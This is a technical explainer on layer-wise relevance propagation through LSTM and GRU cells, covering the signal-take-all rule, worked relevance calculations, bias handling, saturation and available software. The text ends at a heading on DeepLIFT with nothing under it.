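# Layer-wise relevance propagation through the gates of an LSTM

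## The LSTM cell and the basic method of relevance propagation

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a type of neural network for sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the strokes of a pen. It processes one element at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Units called gates control that memory. Each gate outputs a multiplier between 0 and 1 that sets how much new content enters the memory, how much old content stays, or how much of the memory the next layer receives.

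Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a trained network. It starts from the network's score for one answer (say, that a film review is positive) and passes this score backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs. The share of the score that an input or a unit inside the network receives is its relevance. Relevance can be negative. For example, the word "boring" usually counts against the answer "positive".

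LRP comes from work on image classifiers, whose layers mostly add up weighted inputs, so its ordinary rules divide a score among the terms of a sum. An LSTM also multiplies values at every gate and every time step. Applying LRP to an LSTM therefore requires a rule for dividing the relevance of a product between the gate and the content it scales. Most of the direct work on this question dates from 2017 to 2020.

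### The cell

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, described a network with multiplicative units that open and close access to its memory. The version that most LRP studies use has six equations. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, one of the first papers to extend LRP to LSTMs, give them in essentially this form:

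$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$; for text, this is a vector that represents one word. The matrices $W$ hold the trained weights on the input, the matrices $U$ hold those on the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, and the vectors $b$ are biases, constants that the network adds regardless of the input. The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The weighted sum inside the brackets in each of the first four lines is the pre-activation.

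The candidate $g_t$ is the new content available at step $t$, and the input gate $i_t$ scales it before it enters memory. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old memory. The sum of the two results is the cell state $c_t$, the running memory. The output gate $o_t$ then scales a squashed copy of the cell state to give the hidden state $h_t$, which goes to both the next step and the next layer. In the sentiment model of Arras and colleagues, the cell and hidden states start at zero, and a final linear layer turns the last hidden state into one score per class.

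In a single-unit LSTM cell with a previous cell state of 1.0, a forget gate of 0.8, an input gate of 0.9 and a candidate of 0.5, the new cell state is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25. Its tanh is about 0.85, so an output gate of 0.5 gives a hidden state of about 0.42.

In these equations, the current input and the previous hidden state enter all four pre-activations, so a single word can supply new content and, at the same step, change how much of that content the cell stores and how much old memory it keeps. The previous cell state enters only through the product $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$. Information from earlier words therefore reaches step $t$ both through the weighted sums that include $h_{t-1}$ and through the product that includes $c_{t-1}$.

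That last point depends on the version of the cell. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the original design had no forget gate, which Gers and co-workers added later so that the network could reset its own memory. Peephole connections, another addition, feed the cell state into the gates' pre-activations to make precise timing easier to learn. With peepholes, $c_{t-1}$ does reach the input and forget gates, so relevance that those gates receive can also pass back to $c_{t-1}$. Greff and colleagues also trained eight variants of the cell, each with one change, on speech, handwriting and music. Across 5,400 runs, no variant clearly beat the standard cell, which included peepholes, and the forget gate and the output activation function (the tanh applied to the cell state) proved the most critical parts. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and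 Interpreting LSTMs*, leave peepholes out on the grounds that they help with time series but not with language. That chapter writes $z$ for the candidate and $y$ for the hidden state.

### Passing a score back through sums

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP to find out which pixels led a classifier to its decision. The procedure begins after an ordinary forward pass. The output unit for the chosen class receives a relevance equal to its score, and the other output units receive none. Each unit then sends its relevance to the units that fed it, in portions called messages. If $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the message from unit $j$ back to unit $i$, two conditions hold:

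$$
\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.
$$

Relevance is conserved at each unit, so the relevance leaving a unit equals the relevance it received. A lower unit's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives. Together, these rules keep the total relevance constant from layer to layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the output score. The 2019 chapter compares this with Kirchhoff's first law, which states that the electric current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

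For weighted sums, the usual way to choose the messages is the epsilon rule. Suppose unit $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where $x_i$ is the value of lower unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection. Then

$$
R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j .
$$

Each term of the sum gets relevance in proportion to its contribution. The stabiliser $\varepsilon$, a small positive number, keeps the denominator away from zero. The sign function, which counts zero as positive, gives the stabiliser the same sign as the sum so that the two don't cancel. The table shows the calculation for a unit with relevance 2 whose sum has three terms and no bias.

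| Input | Value × weight | Contribution | Relevance, $\varepsilon$ close to 0 | Relevance, $\varepsilon$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 × 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Second | 0.5 × 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Third | 2 × (−0.5) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Total | | 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The third input lowered the sum, so it receives negative relevance. A large stabiliser that raises the denominator from 4 to 5 removes a fifth of the relevance, and a bias of 1 would do the same. Conservation under the epsilon rule is therefore approximate in practice. In 2017, Arras and colleagues let the biases absorb their share of the relevance by default. They also tried a variant that conserves the total exactly by spreading that share evenly over the inputs, but the default identified influential words slightly better.

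A different problem arises when large terms nearly cancel. If the third contribution were −4.9, the sum would be 0.1, and a relevance of 2 would divide into 60, 40 and −98. These shares still add up to 2, but each is far larger than 2 in magnitude. A stabiliser of 0.001, the value used in the 2017 experiments, would shrink them by only about 1 percent.

Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and they give an example of a bad one. If we divide the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, the three inputs in the table get 1, 0.67 and 0.33. These add up to 2, as conservation requires, but the third input appears to support an outcome that it worked against. Conservation alone is therefore not enough to identify a good rule. For a sum, there is at least a natural candidate, because we can read off each term's contribution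 directly.

Activation functions such as tanh need no separate step to divide relevance. Bach and colleagues show that the rule applies to any unit whose value is a function of a sum of terms, each depending on one input. Once the unit's relevance is fixed, the outer function does not affect how it is divided among the terms, and in practice the relevance passes unchanged from the activated value to the pre-activation. Recurrence poses no problem in principle either, because an LSTM unrolled in time, with one copy of the cell per step, is a deep network without loops. Relevance can pass back through the copies one after another.

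Studies that test LRP on LSTMs often compare it with three other methods:

- Gradient times input multiplies each input value by the derivative of the score with respect to that value, which measures how steeply the score changes when the input changes a little.
- Integrated gradients averages that derivative along a straight line from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the actual input, and then multiplies by the difference between the two. As Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, explains, the averaging is meant to deal with saturation, the flat part of a sigmoid or tanh, where the derivative almost vanishes.
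- Occlusion sets an input to zero (for text, usually a whole word vector) and takes the resulting drop in the score, or in the class probability, as that input's relevance.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that LRP and gradient times input each need one forward and one backward pass, whereas occlusion needs a separate forward pass for every word. Neither gradient times input nor occlusion guarantees that the relevances add up to the score.

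### Products, and an earlier case in image networks

Most of the LSTM cell fits the scheme for sums, because the four pre-activations are weighted sums and the cell state is a sum of two terms. The exceptions are the three products, $i_t \odot g_t$, $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ and $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. Each has the form $p = q \cdot s$, where the gate $q$ scales the signal $s$.

In the single-unit cell above, the input gate of 0.9 and the candidate of 0.5 have a product of 0.45, and no part of it comes from either factor alone. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole product, so attribution by removal would assign 0.45 to each factor, or 0.90 in total. Multiplying each factor by the product's derivative with respect to that factor gives the same double count. Conservation rules this out, but it requires only that the two shares add up to the product's relevance, which is one equation for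 two unknowns. The epsilon rule cannot supply the second equation because it divides relevance among the terms of a sum. Logarithms would turn a product of positive factors into a sum, but candidates and cell states are often negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

LRP had met a similar obstacle before anyone applied it to LSTMs. Some image networks of the time contained local renormalisation layers, which damp a unit when its neighbours are active. Bach and colleagues had already noted that such layers would need an approximation, and Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, worked one out. The layer computes

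$$
y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c}},
$$

where $x_k$ is the unit's value, the sum runs over the unit and its neighbours, and $b$ and $c$ are constants (not the bias and cell state of the LSTM). The output is the unit's value times a scaling factor, much as a gated product is a signal times a gate.

Binder and colleagues replaced this expression with a first-order Taylor expansion, an approximation that uses the function's slopes at one point. They took the slopes at the actual input and compared that input with a reference case in which only unit $k$ is active:

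$$
y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^{c}} \; - \; 2bc \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{x_k x_j^2}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}} .
$$

This is a sum, so LRP can distribute relevance among its terms. The first term belongs to the unit, and each remaining term belongs to a neighbour and carries a minus sign. A neighbour that suppressed the unit can therefore receive relevance of the opposite sign, in proportion to the square of its activity. The baseline treats the scaling factor as a constant, which assigns all the relevance to the unit.

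To compare the two treatments, they replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the falling score. A smaller area means the method found the important pixels sooner. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the Taylor treatment lowered the area from 37.10 to 35.47 under the epsilon rule and from 56.13 to 53.82 under a rule that handles positive and negative terms separately, a gain of about 4 percent each. On ImageNet and MIT Places, which have larger images, the gain depended on the settings. With $\varepsilon$ = 1, the best value tested, the Taylor treatment cut the area by 35.84 points on ImageNet and 33.13 on MIT Places. With $\varepsilon$ = 100 it did worse than the baseline on both, and under the other rule the difference was small.

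The signal-take-all rule, which Arras and colleagues published a year later, is the baseline's direct counterpart in LSTMs. It gives all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The baseline's poorer results in image networks are only a weak reason to examine that choice, because an LSTM gate differs from the scaling factor in a renormalisation layer. The scaling factor follows a fixed formula and can only damp a unit in response to activity around it. The gate has its own trained weights on the whole input and previous hidden state, and it may respond to quite different features from those that produced the signal.

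## Passing relevance backwards through one cell

The backward pass that Arras and colleagues proposed in 2017 uses only two rules, the epsilon rule at every sum and the signal-take-all rule at every gated product. The second rule reflects the view that a gate controls the flow of information but is not itself information.

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) derives the pass one equation at a time, starting with an analogy to a person who has two part-time jobs. Suppose the jobs pay 600 and 400 before tax, and the person takes home 750. Take-home pay is a non-linear function of gross pay, but we can still divide it between the jobs in proportion to what each paid, which gives 450 and 300. The LSTM pass divides relevance among the terms of every sum in the cell in the same way. It treats whatever happens to a sum afterwards, including multiplication by a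 gate, like the tax.

### The formulas for one step

At the output layer, with the stabiliser close to zero, the epsilon rule gives each unit of the last hidden state a relevance equal to its contribution to the score, which is its value times its weight. The pass can also start from a difference between two scores. Hao starts from the score for "are" minus the score for "is" to examine why a language model scores "are" higher than "is" after "The keys on the table".

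**Output gate.** In $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, all the relevance goes to the signal $\tanh(c_t)$ and through the tanh to $c_t$. At the last step, where $c_t$ feeds nothing else, this gives

$$
R(c_t) = R(h_t).
$$

**Memory.** The cell state is a sum of two terms, old memory and new content, so each receives relevance in proportion to its size:

$$
R(f_t \odot c_{t-1}) = R(c_t) \odot \frac{f_t \odot c_{t-1}}{c_t}, \qquad
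R(i_t \odot g_t) = R(c_t) \odot \frac{i_t \odot g_t}{c_t}.
$$

These formulas divide element by element and omit the stabiliser. Both terms are gated products, so the signal-take-all rule passes the relevance of $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ to $c_{t-1}$ and that of $i_t \odot g_t$ to the candidate $g_t$.

**Candidate.** The candidate is the tanh of a weighted sum. If $a_{t,j}$ is the pre-activation of candidate unit $j$, then dimension $d$ of the input, unit $k$ of the previous hidden state and the bias receive

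$$
\begin{aligned}
R(x_{t,d}) &= \sum_j \frac{W_{g,jd}\, x_{t,d}}{a_{t,j}}\, R(g_{t,j}), \\
R(h_{t-1,k}) &= \sum_j \frac{U_{g,jk}\, h_{t-1,k}}{a_{t,j}}\, R(g_{t,j}), \\
R(b_{g,j}) &= \frac{b_{g,j}}{a_{t,j}}\, R(g_{t,j}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Hao writes these shares in vector form, with one entry per candidate unit. The sums over $j$ matter in a cell with many units because the next step back needs a separate relevance for each unit of $h_{t-1}$.

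The weight matrices of the three gates do not appear in these formulas, so all the relevance a word receives at its own step comes through the candidate.

In the sentiment model of Arras and colleagues, each word vector has 60 dimensions. A single dimension rarely means anything to a reader, so they add up the 60 relevances to get one score for the word. Because relevances are additive, one can also sum them over a group of words. Hao treats "in front of" as one preposition and sums over its three words.

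### A worked example

This example uses a cell with one unit, no biases, and a score equal to its hidden state $h_t$. The current input is 1, the previous hidden state is 0.5 and the previous cell state is 0.8. The weights on the input and the previous hidden state are 1 and 0.4 for the candidate, 0.5 and 1 for the input gate, 1 and 2 for the forget gate, and 1 and −1 for the output gate.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
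|---|---|---|
| Candidate $g_t$ | tanh(1 + 0.2) | 0.834 |
| Input gate $i_t$ | σ(0.5 + 0.5) | 0.731 |
| Forget gate $f_t$ | σ(1 + 1) | 0.881 |
| Output gate $o_t$ | σ(1 − 0.5) | 0.622 |
| New content $i_t g_t$ | 0.731 × 0.834 | 0.609 |
| Old memory $f_t c_{t-1}$ | 0.881 × 0.8 | 0.705 |
| Cell state $c_t$ | 0.609 + 0.705 | 1.314 |
| Score $h_t$ | 0.622 × tanh(1.314) | 0.539 |

The cell state receives all 0.539 of the relevance. Old memory contributed 0.705 of the cell state's value of 1.314, or 54 percent, so $c_{t-1}$ receives 0.289. The remaining 0.250 goes to the candidate. Its pre-activation of 1.2 is the sum of 1 from the input and 0.2 from the previous hidden state, so $x_t$ receives five sixths of the 0.250 and $h_{t-1}$ receives one sixth.

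| Receives relevance | Relevance | Percentage of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Current input $x_t$ | 0.208 | 39 |
| Previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ | 0.042 | 8 |
| Previous cell state $c_{t-1}$ | 0.289 | 54 |
| The three gates | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.539 | 100 |

(The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

### How gates affect the result without receiving relevance

The signal-take-all rule accounts for the gates' values at the sums, even though it appears to ignore them. Arras and colleagues point out that a gate scales its signal in the forward pass, and the size of the scaled signal determines how much relevance the product receives from the layer above.

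If we lower the forget gate in the worked cell from 0.881 to 0.1 and change nothing else, old memory shrinks from 0.705 to 0.08. The score falls to 0.372, of which $c_{t-1}$ receives 0.043. The relevance of the input rises from 0.208 to 0.274, which is 74 percent of the new score. Most of the relevance has shifted from the past to the present, although the forget gate receives none.

The output gate works differently in this small cell because it multiplies the only quantity that the score depends on. Halving the gate's value halves the score and all three relevances. In a network with many units, each unit's output gate determines how much that unit adds to the sums in the next layer, and therefore its share of the relevance passed back.

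The pass leaves out why each gate took the value it did. In the worked cell, the input of 1 also raised all three gates. If we set the input to zero and recompute everything, the score drops by 0.309, to 0.230. If we set it to zero but hold the gates at their original values, the score drops by only 0.109. By this measure, most of the input's effect on the score runs through the gates. The input's relevance of 0.208 matches neither drop, because LRP divides up the score the cell produced and does not estimate what would happen without the input.

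### Earlier steps

The previous hidden state is itself a gated copy of the previous cell state, since $h_{t-1} = o_{t-1} \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})$. The output-gate rule therefore sends the relevance of $h_{t-1}$ on to $c_{t-1}$, where it joins the relevance that arrived through the forget gate:

$$
R(c_{t-1}) = R(c_t) \odot \frac{f_t \odot c_{t-1}}{c_t} + R(h_{t-1}).
$$

In the worked cell, the total is about 0.33, of which 0.289 came through memory and 0.042 through the candidate. The memory and candidate formulas then split this 0.33 at step $t-1$, and the process repeats back to the first word.

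The same rule of summing incoming relevance applies to larger models. In a stack of LSTM layers, such as Hao's two-layer language model, the lower layer's hidden state also feeds the layer above, so it receives relevance from that layer too. The 2017 sentiment model has two LSTMs, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards. Each has its own backward pass, and a word's relevance is the sum of the two results.

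### The product of forget gates

In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues derived how much relevance can reach a word many steps before the end of the sequence. They used a simplified cell in which the candidate depends on the current input but not on the previous hidden state, so all relevance from the past travels through the cell state.

Consider one unit, and let $T$ be the last step. Write $\rho = R(c_T)/c_T$ for the relevance per unit of cell state, which is 0.41 in the worked cell. New content at step $T$ receives $i_T g_T \rho$, and the previous cell state receives $f_T c_{T-1} \rho$. One step earlier, new content made up the fraction $i_{T-1} g_{T-1} / c_{T-1}$ of the cell state, so its relevance is

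$$
R(i_{T-1} g_{T-1}) = \frac{i_{T-1} g_{T-1}}{c_{T-1}} \cdot f_T\, c_{T-1}\, \rho = f_T \cdot i_{T-1} g_{T-1} \cdot \rho .
$$

The cell state $c_{T-1}$ cancels. Each further step back adds one more forget gate, and content that entered $k$ steps before the end receives

$$
R(i_{T-k}\, g_{T-k}) = \left( \prod_{m=0}^{k-1} f_{T-m} \right) i_{T-k}\, g_{T-k}\, \rho .
$$

The same product appears if we unroll the memory equation in the forward direction. Starting from an empty memory, the final cell state is

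$$
c_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \left( \prod_{m=0}^{k-1} f_{T-m} \right) i_{T-k}\, g_{T-k},
$$

where the product equals 1 for $k = 0$. In the simplified cell, then, the pass gives each step exactly what that step still contributes to the final memory, multiplied by a constant. A word whose content the cell has forgotten gets little relevance because little of it is left.

Early steps can still receive relevance when the forget gate is slightly below one. A constant gate of 0.99 leaves 90 percent of the weight after 10 steps and 61 percent after 50, while a gate of 0.9 leaves 35 percent and 0.5 percent. Arras and colleagues therefore go too far, for gates close to one, when they conclude that only the few most recent steps will receive relevance unless the gate equals one. The size of the original content also matters, so a strong early word can receive more relevance than a weak recent one.

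In a standard LSTM the candidate depends on $h_{t-1}$, so the formula covers only part of the relevance. In the worked cell, 13 percent of the relevance that goes back to step $t-1$ travels through the hidden state without passing through the forget gate at that step. Over many steps, relevance can switch between the two routes at every step, so a single product no longer describes the weight of an early word. The backward pass handles all of these routes correctly without the simplification that the short formula needs.

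### Biases and the stabiliser

The bias is one of the terms in the candidate's sum, so it takes a share of the relevance at every step. The 2019 chapter treats it as a unit with a constant value of 1 and no inputs, so the relevance that reaches it stays there. The biases of the three gates take no share because the gates receive no relevance.

The 2017 paper writes both treatments of the bias as one rule:

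$$
R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} + \dfrac{\varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j) + \delta\, b_j}{N}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j .
$$

Here $N$ is the number of lower units that feed unit $j$. By default, $\delta$ is 0 and the bias absorbs its share of the relevance. Setting $\delta$ to 1 instead spreads that share equally across the $N$ lower units.

Suppose the candidate's pre-activation in the worked cell is still 1.2, but now consists of 0.7 from the input, 0.2 from the previous hidden state and 0.3 from a bias. The forward pass is unchanged, and the candidate again has a relevance of 0.250 to pass back.

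| Receives relevance | Bias absorbs its share | Bias share spread equally |
|---|---|---|
| Current input $x_t$ | 0.146 | 0.177 |
| Previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| Previous cell state $c_{t-1}$ | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Bias $b_g$ | 0.062 | – |
| Total | 0.539 | 0.539 |

Spreading the bias's share equally among the inputs restores the total, but it raises the relevance of the previous hidden state by three quarters although that state has not changed. Equal shares favour small contributors, and even an input of zero gets one, which matters when most inputs are zero. In *XNAP*, Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues (2020) applied the 2017 rules to an LSTM that predicts the next activity in a business process, such as a loan application. They coded each activity as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. When the bias absorbs its share, essentially all of an activity's relevance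 sits on that one entry, whereas equal spreading also gives relevance to activities that did not occur.

In Hao's version of the conservation law, the score equals the relevance of all the words plus the relevance of all the biases. The words' total can be above or below the score. A bias that opposes the rest of the sum receives a share of the opposite sign, so the words at that step receive more relevance than the candidate had. Reports that give word scores as percentages of a prediction should therefore also give the biases' share.

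The stabiliser causes less trouble in this pass than the near-cancellation of large terms might suggest. If we reverse the sign of the candidate in the original worked cell, the new content becomes −0.609 and almost cancels the old memory, leaving a cell state of 0.095 and a score of 0.059. Old memory receives a relevance of 0.437 and new content −0.378. Both are much larger in magnitude than the score, but smaller than the terms they belong to. The relevance arriving at a sum in this pass shrinks along with the sum, so dividing by a small number does not inflate the result. This fits with Arras and colleagues, who in 2019 used no stabiliser on their arithmetic tasks and kept the value of 0.001 for sentiment.

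### Gated recurrent units

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM. It has no separate cell state and no output gate. An update gate $u_t$ mixes the old state with a candidate, and a reset gate $r_t$ scales the old state where it enters the candidate:

$$
h_t = u_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - u_t) \odot g_t .
$$

The second product has a gate of $1 - u_t$, which is not the direct output of a sigmoid but still lies between 0 and 1. Arras and colleagues had allowed for this in 2017, and the signal-take-all rule needs no other change. Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, give the formulas. Without the stabiliser, the candidate receives

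$$
R(g_t) = R(h_t) \odot \frac{(1 - u_t) \odot g_t}{h_t},
$$

and unit $k$ of the old state receives relevance by two routes:

$$
R(h_{t-1,k}) = R(h_{t,k})\, \frac{u_{t,k}\, h_{t-1,k}}{h_{t,k}} + \sum_j \frac{U_{g,jk}\, r_{t,k}\, h_{t-1,k}}{a_{t,j}}\, R(g_{t,j}).
$$

The reset gate appears in the numerator as a multiplier, so it reduces the old state's share of the candidate's relevance without receiving any itself. The update gate alone divides relevance between past and present. With an old state of 0.5, a candidate of 0.8 and an update gate of 0.7, the new state is 0.35 + 0.24 = 0.59, and if that is the score, the two terms receive 0.35 and 0.24. With an update gate of 0.3, they receive 0.15 and 0.56. An LSTM uses separate forget and input gates, which can both be open or both be closed.

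Some papers swap the roles of $u_t$ and $1 - u_t$, which changes the formulas but not the method. Researchers have since applied the approach to networks that process graphs that change over time, such as records of who contacts whom. *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation* (2022) passes relevance through a GRU that tracks each node of the graph. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026) still describes signal-take-all as a widely adopted strategy for gated products and justifies it as the LSTM papers do. This is evidence that the rule remains in use, but not an independent test of it.

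### Software

Arras and colleagues published their code as *LRP for LSTM*, a small Python package that uses the numerical library NumPy. It contains the two-directional sentiment model, and according to its documentation, users can easily extend the code to one-directional LSTMs and to data other than text. The documentation also links to Alexander Warnecke's version, which uses the deep-learning framework TensorFlow 2.1 and can process many sequences at once on a graphics processor.

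*LRP算法*, a post on the Chinese programming site CSDN, reprints the short core of the code with comments. At each time step, the code adds the relevance of $h_t$ to that of $c_t$, then calls one function four times, for $c_{t-1}$, $g_t$, $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. The 2017 formula always returns the stabiliser's share to the lower units, but the code does so only when it also redistributes the bias. According to the comments, redistribution is recommended only for checking that the program conserves relevance. That check must also include the relevance that reaches the initial hidden and cell states. These states are zero and normally receive none, but they get an equal share of each redistributed bias.

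General-purpose LRP libraries offer less help with LSTMs. As of December 2025, the source code of Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, includes built-in LRP support for linear, convolutional and pooling layers, tanh and two other simple functions, but not for LSTMs, GRUs or the sigmoid. Captum raises an error if a model contains any of these unsupported components, unless the user supplies a rule. PyTorch's ready-made LSTM processes a whole sequence in one call, so a rule for it would have to contain the entire backward pass.

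Other PyTorch libraries focus on different kinds of network. Zennit replaces the gradients of PyTorch modules with LRP rules, and its *Getting started* guide demonstrates this on an image classifier. Because its rules attach to whole modules, they cannot be applied to the multiplications inside a ready-made LSTM, so a user would first have to rebuild the cell from separate parts. LXT extends LRP to the attention layers of large language models and vision transformers, and tdhook adapts its rules from Zennit and LXT.

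A more general design may remove the need for special LSTM code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a program that runs LRP on the graph of operations that deep learning frameworks already record for computing gradients. If the framework records each multiplication in the cell separately, a rule for products could apply there directly. The program would still need a way to identify which factor is the gate, because multiplication treats both factors the same.

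The lack of ready-made support affects published work. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts how long a machine part will last, leaves the full backward pass through its LSTM out of scope. Instead, it divides the LSTM's relevance among the input features in proportion to their absolute weights. This shortcut ignores the input values and the gates, so each feature receives the same share of the relevance whatever the machine's sensors recorded. It also cannot show that a feature counts against a prediction that the others support. Readers therefore need to check which calculation a paper used when it reports applying LRP to an LSTM.

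## What the sigmoid and tanh functions do to the calculation

An LSTM cell contains five activation functions: a sigmoid at each of the three gates, a tanh at the candidate and a tanh on the cell state. LRP passes relevance unchanged through each function to its pre-activation, where the epsilon rule divides it. Under the signal-take-all rule, only the two tanh functions need this step. If a rule sends relevance into a gate, the relevance must also pass through the gate's sigmoid, which causes problems that tanh does not.

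### Saturation

Suppose a candidate has a pre-activation of 3, made up of 2 from the current word and 1 from the previous hidden state. Its value is tanh(3) = 0.995. The slope of tanh there is only about 0.01, so gradient times input gives the two terms 0.020 and 0.010, or 0.03 in total. If the candidate's relevance equals its value, LRP gives the same two terms 0.663 and 0.332, which add up to 0.995.

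Both methods divide the amount two to one, so the difference does not affect the ranking within a single unit, but it does when a score combines several units. Suppose the score is the sum of this candidate and another one, whose pre-activation of 0.5 comes from a different word. The other candidate has a value of 0.462, less than half that of the saturated one, but gradient times input gives it 0.393, about 13 times as much as the saturated candidate gets. LRP gives the saturated candidate 0.995 and the other 0.462.

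As in the earlier worked example, these shares differ from the effect of removing a term. Removing the contribution of 1 would lower the saturated candidate only from 0.995 to 0.964, although LRP gives that term a relevance of 0.332. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the extreme case, a small network in which either of two inputs is enough to saturate a unit. Removing one input changes nothing and the gradient is zero for both, yet the inputs together produce the whole output. A method that divides the output among the inputs gives credit to both.

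Saturation is a plausible reason why gradient methods do worse on LSTMs, but the evidence is indirect. Poerner and colleagues joined sentences from different newsgroup posts and counted how often a method's top-ranked word came from a post of the class the network had predicted. Gradient times input succeeded in 79 percent of cases on a GRU but only 59 percent on an LSTM, while LRP succeeded in 82 percent on the GRU and 79 percent on the LSTM. They suggest that gradients work better on GRUs because a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1, where tanh is roughly linear. An LSTM's cell state can grow much larger. If saturation were the whole explanation, integrated gradients should have helped, but with 50 points along the path it succeeded in only 60 percent of cases on the LSTM. They think the approximation may need more points, which would take more computing time.

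Arras and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 chapter that saturation makes their Taylor derivation of the signal-take-all rule, one theoretical argument for LRP, inexact for cells that use tanh.

### The sigmoid's value at zero

Tanh is 0 when its pre-activation is 0, so a candidate whose inputs contribute nothing has no value to explain. The sigmoid is 0.5 at that point. The following identity shows how the two functions are related:

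$$
\sigma(a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{a}{2}\right).
$$

A gate is therefore a constant of 0.5 plus a rescaled tanh, and only the tanh part depends on the inputs. In the previous section's worked cell, the input gate had a pre-activation of 1 and a value of 0.731. The current input and the previous hidden state had raised it from 0.5 by 0.231, less than a third of its value. If this gate received relevance, the usual treatment would divide all of that relevance between the current input and the previous hidden state, as if they had raised the gate's value from zero.

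The signs can also be misleading when a gate is nearly closed. Suppose the current word contributes −2 to the pre-activation and the previous hidden state contributes −1. Together they lower the gate's value from σ(0) = 0.5 to σ(−3) = 0.047. Because both terms have the same sign as their sum, the epsilon rule gives them two thirds and one third of the gate's relevance without changing its sign. If that relevance is positive, the inputs that nearly closed the gate receive positive relevance for the small signal that passed through it.

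### Cancelling terms inside a gate

When large terms in the pre-activation nearly cancel, a tanh unit's value shrinks with the pre-activation, so the relevance shares stay moderate. A sigmoid's value stays near 0.5 while the epsilon rule divides by a number close to zero, so the shares can become very large. The table shows the relevance per unit of contribution when the relevance of the tanh or sigmoid equals its value. The last column subtracts the constant 0.5 from the sigmoid's value first.

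| Pre-activation $a$ | $\tanh(a)/a$ | $\sigma(a)/a$ | $(\sigma(a)-0.5)/a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 50.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

A gate's pre-activation might be 0.02, the sum of 2 from the current word and −1.98 from the previous hidden state. The gate's value is then 0.505. If its relevance is also 0.505, the rule assigns 50.5 to the word and −50.0 to the hidden state. These shares add up to the gate's relevance, but each is about a hundred times larger than it. The rule then passes the hidden state's share back to earlier words.

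A stabiliser doesn't solve this. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the shares shrink by only 5 percent. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, they fall to 4.6 and −4.5, which is still nine times the gate's relevance. The stabiliser then absorbs 91 percent of the total.

It is less clear how much this problem matters in trained networks. In their sentiment experiment, Arras and colleagues needed a stabiliser of 0.2 for a rule that divides relevance between gate and signal in proportion to their values. With smaller stabilisers, from 0.001 to 0.1, the rule was numerically unstable. But 0.001 was enough for a rule that splits relevance equally between them, even though this rule also sends relevance into the gates. The instability therefore probably came mainly from the proportional rule's denominator, the sum of gate and signal, which can reach zero when the signal is negative.

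The signal-take-all rule avoids all of these difficulties because it never redistributes relevance from a gate to the gate's inputs. This practical advantage holds whether or not gates should receive relevance in principle.

### DeepLIFT: explaining a difference from a reference

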